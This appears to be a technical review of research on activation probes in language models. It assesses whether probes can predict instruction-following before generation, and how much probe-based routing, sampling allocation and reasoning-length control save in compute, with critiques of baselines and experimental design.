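The earliest position the Apple team probed is at the end of the prompt. They call it the "first token" because the model produces the first token of its response from the vector there. A probe at this position therefore predicts whether the model will follow the instruction before the model has written anything.

The team tested the probes in two ways:

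| Test | Tasks | Instruction types | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | unseen | seen in training | 0.74–0.88 |
| New instruction types | seen in training | unseen | 0.50–0.56 |

On new tasks, the probes score in the same range as probes for success at maths. On new instruction types, they are close to useless. With 100 prompts for a type, half of them failures, a probe that guessed at random would typically score about 0.06 above or below 0.5, so even 0.56 is weak evidence of any transfer.

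The team also tried 25 types instead of five, and the forecasts for unseen types didn't improve. This makes it less likely that five were too few for a probe to learn what the types have in common.

### Does the probe only recognize the type of instruction?

In the test on new tasks, the team trained and scored each probe on all five instruction types together. If a model follows some types more often than others, part of a probe's score can come from identifying the type.

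In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) studied how OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters represent instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym". They wrote 200 rephrasings of each instruction and recorded the activations at the last token of each one. The activations formed a separate cluster for each instruction, whatever the wording, and a linear classifier could tell the instructions apart.

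The models also used this information. When the researchers removed the instruction from a prompt and copied its activations onto a filler token, the model ranked the correct answer higher among possible next tokens. The model had therefore stored a summary of the instruction before it processed the word the instruction applied to. A probe at the end of the prompt can probably find that summary too, since the model needs it to start its answer.

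Type recognition would also explain why the Apple probes fail on new instruction types. Suppose a probe has learned only that the model usually includes a required keyword and often uses a forbidden one. On a test set containing only a third instruction type, the probe would have no basis for ranking one prompt above another, so its AUROC would be about 0.5.

Another explanation fits equally well: each type of instruction might have its own real signs that the model will fail. For example, a forbidden word is harder to avoid when it is central to the task, and a required closing sentence may be easier to omit after a long answer. A probe could learn both patterns and still be unable to predict whether the model will follow a third type of instruction.

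Computing AUROC separately for each instruction type, on unseen tasks, would distinguish between these explanations. Without those scores, 0.74 to 0.88 is best read as an upper estimate of how well the probes predict whether a model will follow a given type of instruction.

### How much can base rates explain?

A newer experiment shows that type can have a large effect. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, studied whether Llama-3.1-8B would leave five ingredients out of a recipe: garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The probes read the activations at the last prompt token and predicted whether the model's recipe would omit each ingredient. Agarwal trained them on 900 dishes and tested them on 100 others, for a total of 500 predictions.

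The model omitted heavy cream from 94% of the recipes and garlic from only 19%. Someone who knew these rates, but not the dish, could always guess that a recipe would leave out cream and include garlic. Guessing the more common outcome for each of the five ingredients is right 77.4% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of the probes.

| Layer | Linear probe | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
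| 8 | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| 16 | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| 24 | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| 32 (last) | 68.4% | 78.4% |

At layer 8, both probes did exactly as well as the rule on every ingredient, so they had apparently learned only the rates. The best probe beat the rule by 6.4 points, or 32 predictions out of 500. Soy sauce and sugar account for 30 of those 32. If Agarwal had used the weaker baseline of always predicting the more common outcome, which is right 65% of the time, the same probe would have beaten it by almost 19 points.

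Scoring each prediction by the ingredient's overall rate of omission, and ignoring the dish, gives an AUROC of about 0.77 over the 500 predictions. That is within the range the Apple team found for new tasks, in a test that also had five instruction types. An AUROC in the high 0.70s can therefore come from the instruction type alone. This doesn't show that the Apple team's probes relied on the same shortcut, because their models' success rates may have differed less from type to type.

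Even the 6.4-point gain may have little to do with whether the model follows an instruction. An ingredient can be missing because the model avoided it or because the dish doesn't normally use it. A Scandinavian salmon recipe, for example, rarely contains soy sauce, whatever the instructions. The probe may therefore have detected the cuisine. Agarwal points out that this would explain why the gain is concentrated in soy sauce and sugar, the two ingredients whose relevance varies most between dishes.

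Treating this as a test of compliance has another problem. Agarwal trained versions of the model to avoid all five ingredients without stating the ban in the prompt, and the successful versions left out all five in about 90% of dishes. The probed model used garlic in 81% of its recipes, so it can't be one of them. It seems to have been either the original model or a version whose training failed. If so, the probe was predicting the ordinary contents of a recipe.

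The most accurate forecast came from asking the model which ingredients it would personally use. In Agarwal's test, its answers predicted its recipes with 87.8% accuracy, 4 percentage points better than the best probe. The comparison isn't quite fair, because listing the ingredients is already a large part of writing a recipe, and asking requires the model to generate text. But asking may be the simpler method for applications where generating a short extra answer is acceptable.

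Agarwal suggests repeating the experiment with code, using an instruction to avoid an outdated library function. A program could then check whether a task calls for the function and whether the model used it. If the test included only tasks where the instruction mattered, a probe could no longer succeed by detecting tasks where it was irrelevant.

### Steering towards compliance

The Apple team also tested whether their direction affects what a model does by adding it to the activations while the model answered. Mistral's success rate rose from 0.58 to 0.64. The direction did better than random ones, and the quality of the responses didn't suffer.

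The comparison with random directions makes this better evidence than the steering of Qwen2.5-Math along a difficulty direction, which had no such control. There is no obvious reason why a direction that only encoded the instruction type would improve compliance. But the gain is small, and the model still failed on 36% of prompts.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The team varied the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the instruction and the wording of the prompt, and compared the effects on the activations. The direction was more closely related to wording than to either kind of difficulty, although the name "instruction-following dimension" suggests something like an intention to comply or a judgement of how hard compliance will be.

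If that is right, a probe can give different forecasts for two prompts that ask for the same thing, because the model handles one phrasing better. Users could then run a probe on several versions of a request and send the one with the best forecast. But the analysis used only 20 prompts, too few to establish the finding for five instruction types, let alone for instructions in general. The finding also makes a text baseline more important, because a classifier that reads only the prompt's text might detect helpful phrasing too.

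A weak steering effect doesn't prove that a representation is unimportant, because steering can fail to show its full effect. When Bigoulaeva and colleagues copied instruction activations at two layers together, the effect was larger than the sum of the effects of copying each layer separately. A linear probe can detect the instruction from a single layer, yet changing that layer alone may do little.

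*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes a common problem with steering, in which emphasizing the instruction too much makes the text worse. Its method adjusts the steering strength at each step of the response, according to how plausible the resulting text is. This may be a better way to improve compliance, but it doesn't predict whether the model will comply, since the adjustment happens while the model writes.

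### No signal before the response?

Rocchetti and Ferrara seem to reach the opposite conclusion about forecasting. They trained probes on three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using nine tasks. These included writing a sentence of a given length, producing valid JSON (a data format), including or avoiding a word, and writing in a formal style. At the formatting tokens between the prompt and the response, the probes' accuracy was close to 50%, about the same as guessing. It rose sharply once the response began, stayed at 85% to 95%, and peaked at the token that ends the response. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning in advance.

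The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow, because the models didn't write the responses during the experiment. According to the appendix, Rocchetti and Ferrara assembled a fixed set of texts from four language models and from existing collections of web pages, news and reviews. They placed each text after a prompt and ran the model over the whole sequence to record its activations.

To get examples of failure, they mostly swapped texts between prompts. A sentence that correctly answers a request for 20 words becomes a wrong answer to a request for five:

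| Prompt asks for | Text placed after it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | a 5-word sentence | followed |
| 5 words | a 20-word sentence | not followed |
| 20 words | a 20-word sentence | followed |
| 20 words | a 5-word sentence | not followed |

A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical in the first two rows. The probe must give both rows the same score, although only one has the label "followed". The same is true of the last two rows. The researchers chose which text came after the prompt, and the prompt contains no information about their choice. With equal numbers of each label for every prompt, no probe can exceed 50% accuracy at this position, however well the activations represent the model's abilities.

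Now suppose the model wrote its own sentences, and managed the right length 95% of the time for five words and 40% of the time for 20. A forecast that used only the requested number would have an AUROC of 0.81. The prompts and the activations are the same as before, and only the source of the responses has changed. (This forecast would also be available from the text of the prompt, so it wouldn't show that the model has any special knowledge of itself.)

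The design therefore guarantees a near-chance result, which doesn't refute the Apple team's forecasts. A proper comparison would label each of the three models' own answers to the prompts and train the probes on the same formatting tokens. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) likewise always uses probes to predict an attribute of the model's own response to the prompt, such as its length.

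### Judging a response that is already there

Rocchetti and Ferrara's results from within the response are more informative. They show that a model's activations differ between text that fits the request and text that doesn't, even when the model didn't write it, so probing them is closer to checking existing text than to predicting whether the model will follow an instruction.

Their errors are also easy to spot, because the requested character counts (30, 50, 100, 140, 200 and 280) are so far apart that a rough sense of length is enough to notice a swapped text. Accuracy on this task, averaged over all positions, was 82% to 84%. If the three kinds of position counted equally and accuracy was 50% at the one before the response, it must have been almost perfect at the other two. Language models are poor at counting characters, so the activations probably didn't contain an exact count.

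For all three models, accuracy was already high early in the response, when there is often no way to tell how long a text will be. The probes may therefore have used other cues, such as differences in style between short and long texts. A control by Rocchetti and Ferrara also suggests this. They measured how strongly the probes' directions appeared in ordinary text written without any instruction. The signal was mostly weak for Llama, as it should be, but for Qwen it was often stronger than in text that followed an instruction.

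*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?* (Heo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested the effect of obvious errors. It is separate from the Apple team's forecasting study, which Juyeon Heo also led. In this study too, the probes judged completed responses.

| Responses to judge | AUROC of the probes |
|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 0.72–0.79 |
| Subtle errors | 0.51–0.58 |
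| Realistic responses | 0.61–0.72 |

The first two sets control for length, because right and wrong answers often differ in length, which a probe could use as a shortcut. With subtle errors, the probes did hardly better than guessing, even though the model had processed the whole response. This makes it less likely that a probe could predict a small error, such as including one keyword too few, from the prompt alone.

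These scores are mostly lower than the 0.74 to 0.88 for forecasts, but the two kinds of test depend on different information. When the model writes its own responses, a probe can score higher by detecting which prompts usually lead to failure. That information doesn't help when researchers match right and wrong responses to the same prompts, so the probe has to detect differences in the responses themselves.

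### Is there one signal for compliance?

The studies agree much more on whether models have a single, general signal for following instructions. Rocchetti and Ferrara trained a separate probe for each of nine tasks and one general probe on all nine. The table compares the probes' accuracy, averaged over layers and positions.

| Model | Average of the nine task probes | General probe |
|---|---|---|
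| Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 72% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% | 63% |

These averages include the positions before the response, where every probe was bound to fail, so the gaps within the response are probably larger. A general probe could also do worse just because one set of weights has to work for nine tasks. The results of the other tests are harder to dismiss.

When Rocchetti and Ferrara applied each task's probe to the other eight tasks, most did poorly. Among the exceptions was Llama's topic probe, which reached 78% to 87% on sentiment and on avoiding a word. Rocchetti and Ferrara also removed from the activations everything the general probe relied on, and most of the task probes hardly got worse. If the tasks shared a signal of compliance, removing it should have made all the task probes worse.

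Probes for length, JSON and avoiding a word exceeded 90% accuracy within the first layers, while those for sentiment, topic, formality and toxicity did best in later layers. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that models follow instructions by combining many separate skills and have no universal mechanism for checking whether they have complied.

This fits the Apple team's failure to forecast compliance with new types of instruction. The two results are independent and come from different positions and different kinds of response. Together they make it doubtful that more training data would produce a probe for compliance in general. Anyone who wants forecasts would need labelled examples of each type of instruction.

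Ashok and May (2025) are more optimistic in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. Their probes use only the prompt to predict several kinds of behaviour, including whether the model will fail to produce the requested output format. If the prediction is confident enough, their system acts on it without generating any text. The probes worked on datasets they weren't trained on and improved with model size, but did worse when the responses were long.

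Their success on new datasets is consistent with the Apple team's result. A probe for format failures still predicts format failures when the questions change, and new questions are more like a new task than a new type of instruction. The trouble with long responses limits practical use, since many instructions apply to whole essays or reports.

### Prompts with many instructions

Real prompts often contain several instructions, and models fail these prompts more often. None of these studies tests a prompt probe on them, and Rocchetti and Ferrara leave that to future work.

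Any probe would have to beat a simple baseline, the number of instructions in the prompt. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in 77% of prompts with five instructions and 46% of prompts with 15. On an equal mixture of the two, using the number of instructions alone to predict whether the model follows them all would give an AUROC of 0.66.

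*Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) measured how often models comply with each instruction in a list. Nearly all the models got noticeably worse with more than 15 instructions. With 15 or fewer, compliance seemed to depend more on which instructions the prompt combined than on how many there were. Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models were also more likely to follow instructions that came later in the prompt.

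A useful baseline would therefore include the number, types and order of the instructions, all of which are visible in the text. A probe might improve on this baseline by detecting conflicts, such as a request for a detailed answer in under 50 words. It could also predict separately whether the model will follow each instruction, so a user would know which ones to rephrase.

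## Do these forecasts save computing power?

These forecasts usually save about 10% to 30% of computing power, often with a small loss of accuracy. The best-known figure is much higher. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that choosing a model for each MATH problem matched the accuracy of their most accurate setting at about 70% lower cost. But running GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort instead of high, without a probe, saves just as much and lowers accuracy by only 0.6 points.

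### Choosing a model for each problem

Their router chooses among five options: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepSeek's 7B reasoning model, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. Each option has its own probe, which predicts the chance p that the option will solve the problem by majority vote over five answers. Each option also has a cost c, the average price of its answers on the training problems, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The router picks the option with the highest value of

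p − λc

The number λ sets how much accuracy the user will give up to save money. Suppose a cheap model has a predicted success of 0.85 and costs 0.1, while a strong model has a predicted success of 0.95 and costs 1.0. With λ = 0.2, the cheap model scores 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83 and the strong one scores 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the router picks the cheap model. With λ = 0.05, the scores are 0.845 and 0.90, so it picks the strong one. The two models score equally when λ is about 0.11.

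If one model's forecasts are all 10 points too high, the router will overuse that model even if its probe has a perfect AUROC.

### The 70% saving on MATH

The table shows results on 5,000 MATH problems. Costs are in dollars at a commercial provider's prices and cover five answers per problem.

| Choice | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | 3.28 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 4.00 |
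| Always GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | 11.78 |
| Always DeepSeek 7B | 91.4% | 18.43 |
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 40.00 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | 12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | 26.18 |
| Text-embedding router | 92.0% | 38.60 |

The headline saving of 69% comes from comparing the router, which costs $12.56, with high effort, which costs $40.00. Medium effort alone saves 71%. The router costs 7% more than medium effort and solves about 35 more of the 5,000 problems.

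The probes do help somewhat. In another table, which excludes the cost of reading the prompts, the router with λ = 0.20 reaches 91.7% accuracy for $10.35. That is 12% cheaper than medium effort and slightly more accurate. With λ = 0, cost does not affect the router's choices, but it still costs a third less than high effort and is at least 1.1 points more accurate than any single option in the pool. This is better evidence for the probes than the 70% figure, because no fixed choice could match that accuracy even at a higher cost.

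The text-embedding router did much worse, but the comparison is weak. It sent 94% of the problems to the high setting, so it hardly routed at all, and Lugoloobi and colleagues report only one result for it on each dataset. With a heavier penalty on compute, it might have come closer.

### GSM8K and AIME 2025

On GSM8K, the best policy is to use one cheap model for every problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves 94.5% of the problems for $0.43, while GPT-OSS-20B at high effort solves 94.4% for $2.14. The router also solves 94.5%, but costs $0.47.

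In Lugoloobi and colleagues' breakdown, the router at this accuracy sent only 47% of the problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 49% to GPT-OSS-20B at low effort, the less accurate of the two on GSM8K. This contradicts their description of the router as identifying Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the cheapest good option.

The results on AIME 2025 look more favourable to the router. High effort solves 28 of the 30 problems for $1.74, and medium effort solves 25 for $0.49. The router solves 28 for $1.13, about 35% less than high effort, and no cheaper single option solves as many.

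But this result depends on three problems. High effort solves all 28 problems that any option solves, and medium effort solves all but three of them. The router sent 16 problems to high effort and nearly all the rest to medium, so it mainly had to include those three among the 16. Choosing 16 problems at random would include all three about 14% of the time.

### How was λ chosen?

Lugoloobi and colleagues vary λ to get different trade-offs between cost and accuracy. They don't describe choosing λ on validation data, so they seem to have picked their headline results from those on the test problems. The matching result uses λ = 0.10 on MATH and λ = 0.04 on AIME 2025. With λ = 0.08, close to the MATH value, the router solves 26 AIME problems instead of 28.

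This selection probably matters little on MATH, because the test set is large and λ is a single number. On AIME 2025, a user who had to fix λ in advance could easily have failed to match the reported result.

### The gap to a perfect router

An oracle is an imaginary router that has perfect forecasts of which options will succeed. Of the options that would solve the problem, it picks the one that uses the least computing power. If none would, it picks the option that uses the least overall.

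| Dataset | Best single option | Oracle accuracy | Oracle cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 92.0% | 95.7% | 6.37 |
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 97.8% | 0.40 |
| AIME 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0.55 |

On MATH, the oracle sends 87% of problems to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and costs less than a sixth as much as high effort. The probe router achieves less than a third of the possible accuracy gain on MATH and almost none on GSM8K.

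Better probes could not close the whole gap, because the oracle's lead is partly luck. Suppose five models each solve a problem half the time, independently. In 97% of cases at least one succeeds, and the oracle picks one that did. A router given only the true probabilities still succeeds half the time. Majority voting reduces this luck but doesn't remove it.

### The cost of the forecasts

The router has to process each prompt with every option before it can choose one. GPT-OSS-20B processes it three times, once for each effort setting. This costs little compared with generating answers. If a MATH problem is about 100 tokens long, processing all 5,000 problems five times costs about $0.30 at the prices Lugoloobi and colleagues use.

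The labels for training the probes cost more. Sampling five answers from every option for the 7,500 training and validation problems would cost about $116 at the same prices. The router's savings over always using high effort would cover that after about 21,000 problems. The λ = 0.10 router would never recover the labeling cost compared with always using medium effort, because it is more expensive per problem.

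To get the activations, a company would have to run all three models itself and keep them loaded, so its costs could be quite different from these prices.

### Routing between two models

A cascade needs only one probe. The cheap model processes the prompt, and if the probe predicts that this model's chance of success is below a threshold, the strong model answers instead. Lugoloobi and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.6 matched the strong model's 91.2% accuracy at 17% lower cost.

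The paper's text lists the models as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its figure caption lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B and GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. The caption is probably right, because neither Qwen model comes close to 91% on MATH. If so, 17% is a more realistic estimate of what a probe saves than 70%, because it comes from a comparison with a sensible fixed setting instead of the one that uses the most computing power.

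### One small model that reads for all

Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues avoid two of these problems in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026). They chose λ on validation problems and used one small model, Qwen3-4B, to read each prompt and forecast the success of all eight options. They translated 3,000 MATH problems into nine other languages and kept 15% of the problems, in all ten languages, for testing.

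| Policy | Success rate | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 85.9% | – |
| Router, λ chosen for accuracy | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| Router, λ chosen to match high effort | 85.5% | 22.9% |
| Router trained on English only | 80.8% | 33.7% |

The gain of 0.7 points is small compared with the router's 95% interval of 84.8% to 88.3%, but the saving is much larger than chance variation would explain. Routing also depends on accurate probabilities. The English-only router still ranked problems fairly well in other languages, but its probabilities were inaccurate. Rescaling them raised the success rate to 85.0%, with a saving of 10.8%.

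These figures are more trustworthy than the 70%, but Paganelli and colleagues compare the router only with the most accurate option. Their pool leaves out GPT-OSS-20B's medium setting, the strongest alternative on MATH. They also don't test a router that uses only the text. Even the prompt's language could help, since Qwen3-4B solves 72% of the problems in English and 14% in Swahili.

### Routers on new kinds of task

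A router trained on one set of tasks may fail on another. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, using two collections of benchmarks, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models), with mostly older models. They trained each router on all but one of the benchmarks in a collection and tested it on the one left out.

The simplest router finds the 100 training prompts most similar to the new one and averages each model's results and costs on them. Torti and colleagues measured similarity once with a text embedding and once with activations from layer 21 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last prompt token. A second method, Family Adaptation, estimates how much a new prompt resembles each training benchmark and weights the models' past results accordingly. The scores below are average accuracy minus λ times cost, averaged over 13 values of λ.

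| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.662 | 0.758 |
| Similar prompts, text embedding | 0.662 | 0.753 |
| Similar prompts, activations | 0.701 | 0.773 |
| Family Adaptation, text embedding | 0.701 | 0.760 |
| Family Adaptation, activations | 0.716 | 0.777 |
| NVIDIA team's activation router | 0.695 | 0.783 |

The fixed baseline is strong because it uses the best single model for each value of λ, chosen using only training data. Routers that used activations beat both this baseline and routers that used the text embedding. But at λ = 0, where only accuracy counts, no router beat the best single model. The accuracy gain that Lugoloobi and colleagues found on MATH may therefore depend on training the probes on problems from the same dataset.

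On RouterBench, much of the advantage comes from distinguishing multiple-choice questions from open ones. Activations separate the two almost perfectly, while the text embedding often mixes them up. When Torti and colleagues restricted the text router to training prompts with the same answer format, its score rose from 0.662 to 0.697, close to the activation version's 0.701. On SPROUT, the same restriction closed only about a quarter of the gap.

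On RouterBench, the activations helped mainly by predicting how much each model's answer would cost. Using them only for the cost estimates raised the score to 0.697, while using them only for the success estimates raised it to 0.675. On SPROUT, the success estimates mattered more.

### How many answers to sample

Instead of choosing a model, a system can choose how many answers to sample from one model. Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning How Hard to Think*, developed an early version. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that attempt number b is the first success is

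p(1 − p)^(b−1)

The system always gives the next attempt to the problem where one more attempt would most increase the chance of success. Suppose three problems have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, and the system has six attempts to share among them. Giving each problem two attempts solves 0.99 + 0.51 + 0 = 1.50 problems on average. The best split gives two attempts to the first problem, four to the second and none to the third, and solves 1.75 on average.

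Damani and colleagues predicted p from the prompt and compared the results with giving every problem the same number of attempts.

| Task | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mathstral-7B | 25–50% fewer samples at budgets of 8 or more |
| Code | StarCoder-15B | clear gains below 8 samples, mixed above |
| Chat | Gemma-7B | 0–10% fewer samples |

On chat, even perfect forecasts would have saved only 15% to 25%. On code, one version of the method did worse than equal sampling at high budgets. The model failed every attempt at half of the coding problems, and small forecasting errors on those problems wasted attempts. If the system gives a hopeless problem a 1% chance, a first attempt at it appears to be more useful than a seventh attempt at a problem that the model solves half the time, which adds only 0.8 percentage points to the chance of solving it. Grouping problems with similar forecasts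 and giving each group one budget fixed this.

Damani and colleagues measured the maths savings by assuming a perfect checker, which recognizes a correct answer whenever one appears among the samples. Unit tests can do this for code, but maths problems seldom come with such a checker. They also adjusted the language model itself to make the maths forecasts, so those results don't come from a probe on unchanged activations. They did not compare either method with a text classifier.

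More recent systems apply the idea to majority voting, which needs no checker. *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026) describes a probe that predicts the entropy of a model's answers to a question, a measure of how much they vary. The system then samples one to N answers, in proportion to the predicted entropy. In *Breaking the Pre-Sampling Barrier* (2026), a probe only separates easy questions from hard ones. The model answers easy questions once and keeps sampling on hard ones until enough of its answers agree.

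Both have strong alternatives that need no probe, because the first few samples already reveal a lot about a question. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that stops sampling once the answers so far provide enough evidence, taking into account the model's confidence in each answer. On GSM8K with Gemma-3-4B, it cut the computation needed for majority voting by up to 70% without lowering accuracy. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) points out a drawback of such methods, which is that the total computation is unknown until sampling ends. Its own method fixes the total in advance and divides it among questions according to how well their early samples agree. A prompt probe can also fix the total in advance, and for an easy question it can avoid the second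 sample that any test of agreement requires.

### Switching reasoning on or off

Many reasoning models answer briefly if the prompt already contains an empty block of reasoning. In *ThinkSwitcher*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the model's activations for the question to predict two success rates, one with long reasoning and one without. The model reasons at length only if the predicted gain is above a threshold of 3 to 5 points.

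To decide when a model should use long reasoning, it is better to predict how much the reasoning would raise its success rate than to predict how hard the problem is. If a model would solve a problem 2% of the time without reasoning and 3% with it, the problem is very hard, but long reasoning would mostly waste tokens.

The table gives average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks for three DeepSeek models, with the average number of tokens in brackets. The text classifier is a modern version of BERT, trained on the same problems.

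| Model | Always long | Always short | Activations | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 50.5% (8,687) | 37.5% (2,120) | 48.7% (5,803) | 45.0% (4,396) |
| 7B | 64.6% (7,617) | 46.0% (1,079) | 62.8% (5,405) | 60.7% (6,021) |
| 14B | 68.6% (7,098) | 46.1% (1,284) | 66.9% (5,603) | 65.0% (5,983) |

The activation switch saves 21% to 33% of the tokens and loses 1.7 or 1.8 points of accuracy. Choosing the long mode at random for some of the problems would also save tokens, so the switch should be compared with random choice that uses the same number of tokens. For the 7B model, at 5,405 tokens per problem, the switch scores 62.8% and random choice would score about 58.3%. The switch's lead is about 4 points for the other two models. The text classifier's lead over random choice is 3 points for the smallest model and less than 1 point for the others.

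This is some of the best evidence that prompt activations save computing power. On each of the three larger competition sets, the 7B switch beats random choice by 4 to 5 points, so its lead doesn't come only from telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. On GSM8K and MATH, though, the lead is under 1 point. Liang and colleagues set a different threshold for each model to get a good balance of accuracy and computing power, apparently by looking at the test results, so the figures may be slightly too favorable.

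*The Zero-Step Thinking* reports smaller savings in an independent comparison of nine methods. One method uses a probe designed to assess intermediate answers during reasoning. The table compares the results of applying this probe before reasoning begins with those of always reasoning.

| DeepSeek model | GSM8K | MATH | GPQA-diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 6% fewer tokens, −1.3 points | 9% fewer, −1.2 | 25% fewer, −2.1 |
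| 7B | 17% fewer, −0.7 | 4% fewer, −0.8 | 3% fewer, −0.5 |
| 32B | 4% fewer, +0.2 | 1% fewer, +0.2 | 6% fewer, +3.1 |

Even perfect forecasts would have saved little for the 32B model, because turning reasoning off for every question shortened its GSM8K answers by only 12% and made its MATH answers slightly longer. The probe's savings for the smaller models were also unstable. It had been repurposed from a different task, whereas Liang and colleagues trained theirs to predict the benefit of reasoning.

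Other systems make the decision slightly later or without a probe. *Self-Route* (2025) describes a linear router that reads the activations after the model has written a short preliminary output, which gives the router more information than the prompt alone. The survey *Don't Overthink It* (2025) covers models trained to select their own way of reasoning. One of them, the Adaptive Reasoning Model, selects from four formats. This approach needs no separate router but requires retraining the model.

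### Setting a token budget

*DiffAdapt* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a probe to choose one of three settings, each with its own prompt, sampling temperature and token limit. "Normal" questions get the full limit, "easy" ones get 40% of it, and "hard" ones get 50%. The limit for hard questions is low because the model will probably fail them however long it reasons.

The probe is a small neural network that reads the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt. To make its labels, the team sampled ten answers to each training problem and sorted the problems by how often the model was right and how uncertain it was about each token. With DiffAdapt, Qwen3-4B generated 22% fewer tokens than it did with the normal setting for every problem, and two 7B models generated about 10% fewer.

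The normal setting allows the most tokens of the three, so some saving is guaranteed whenever the probe picks another. Comparing accuracy under the same overall token limit is more informative, and on that measure DiffAdapt generally did better than any single setting. The exception was models already trained to reason briefly, for which using the easy setting on every question was slightly better when limits were tight. The team didn't test a text classifier, which could have shown whether choosing the setting requires activations.

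One of their checks suggests the quality of the forecast may matter less than the choice of settings. A probe trained on only 30% of the data did worse on average (68.5% accuracy against 70.9%) but better at the tightest limit (64.5% against 59.3%). Perhaps its forecasts led to the easy setting more often, which suits a tight limit.

DiffAdapt also cut the time for 40 olympiad problems from 64 minutes to 10, far more than a 22% cut in tokens would explain. The server handled ten problems at a time, and a few very long answers can hold up a whole batch, so the lower token limits probably account for most of the time saved. The easy and hard settings impose low limits without any probe, but Liu and colleagues didn't time either one alone.
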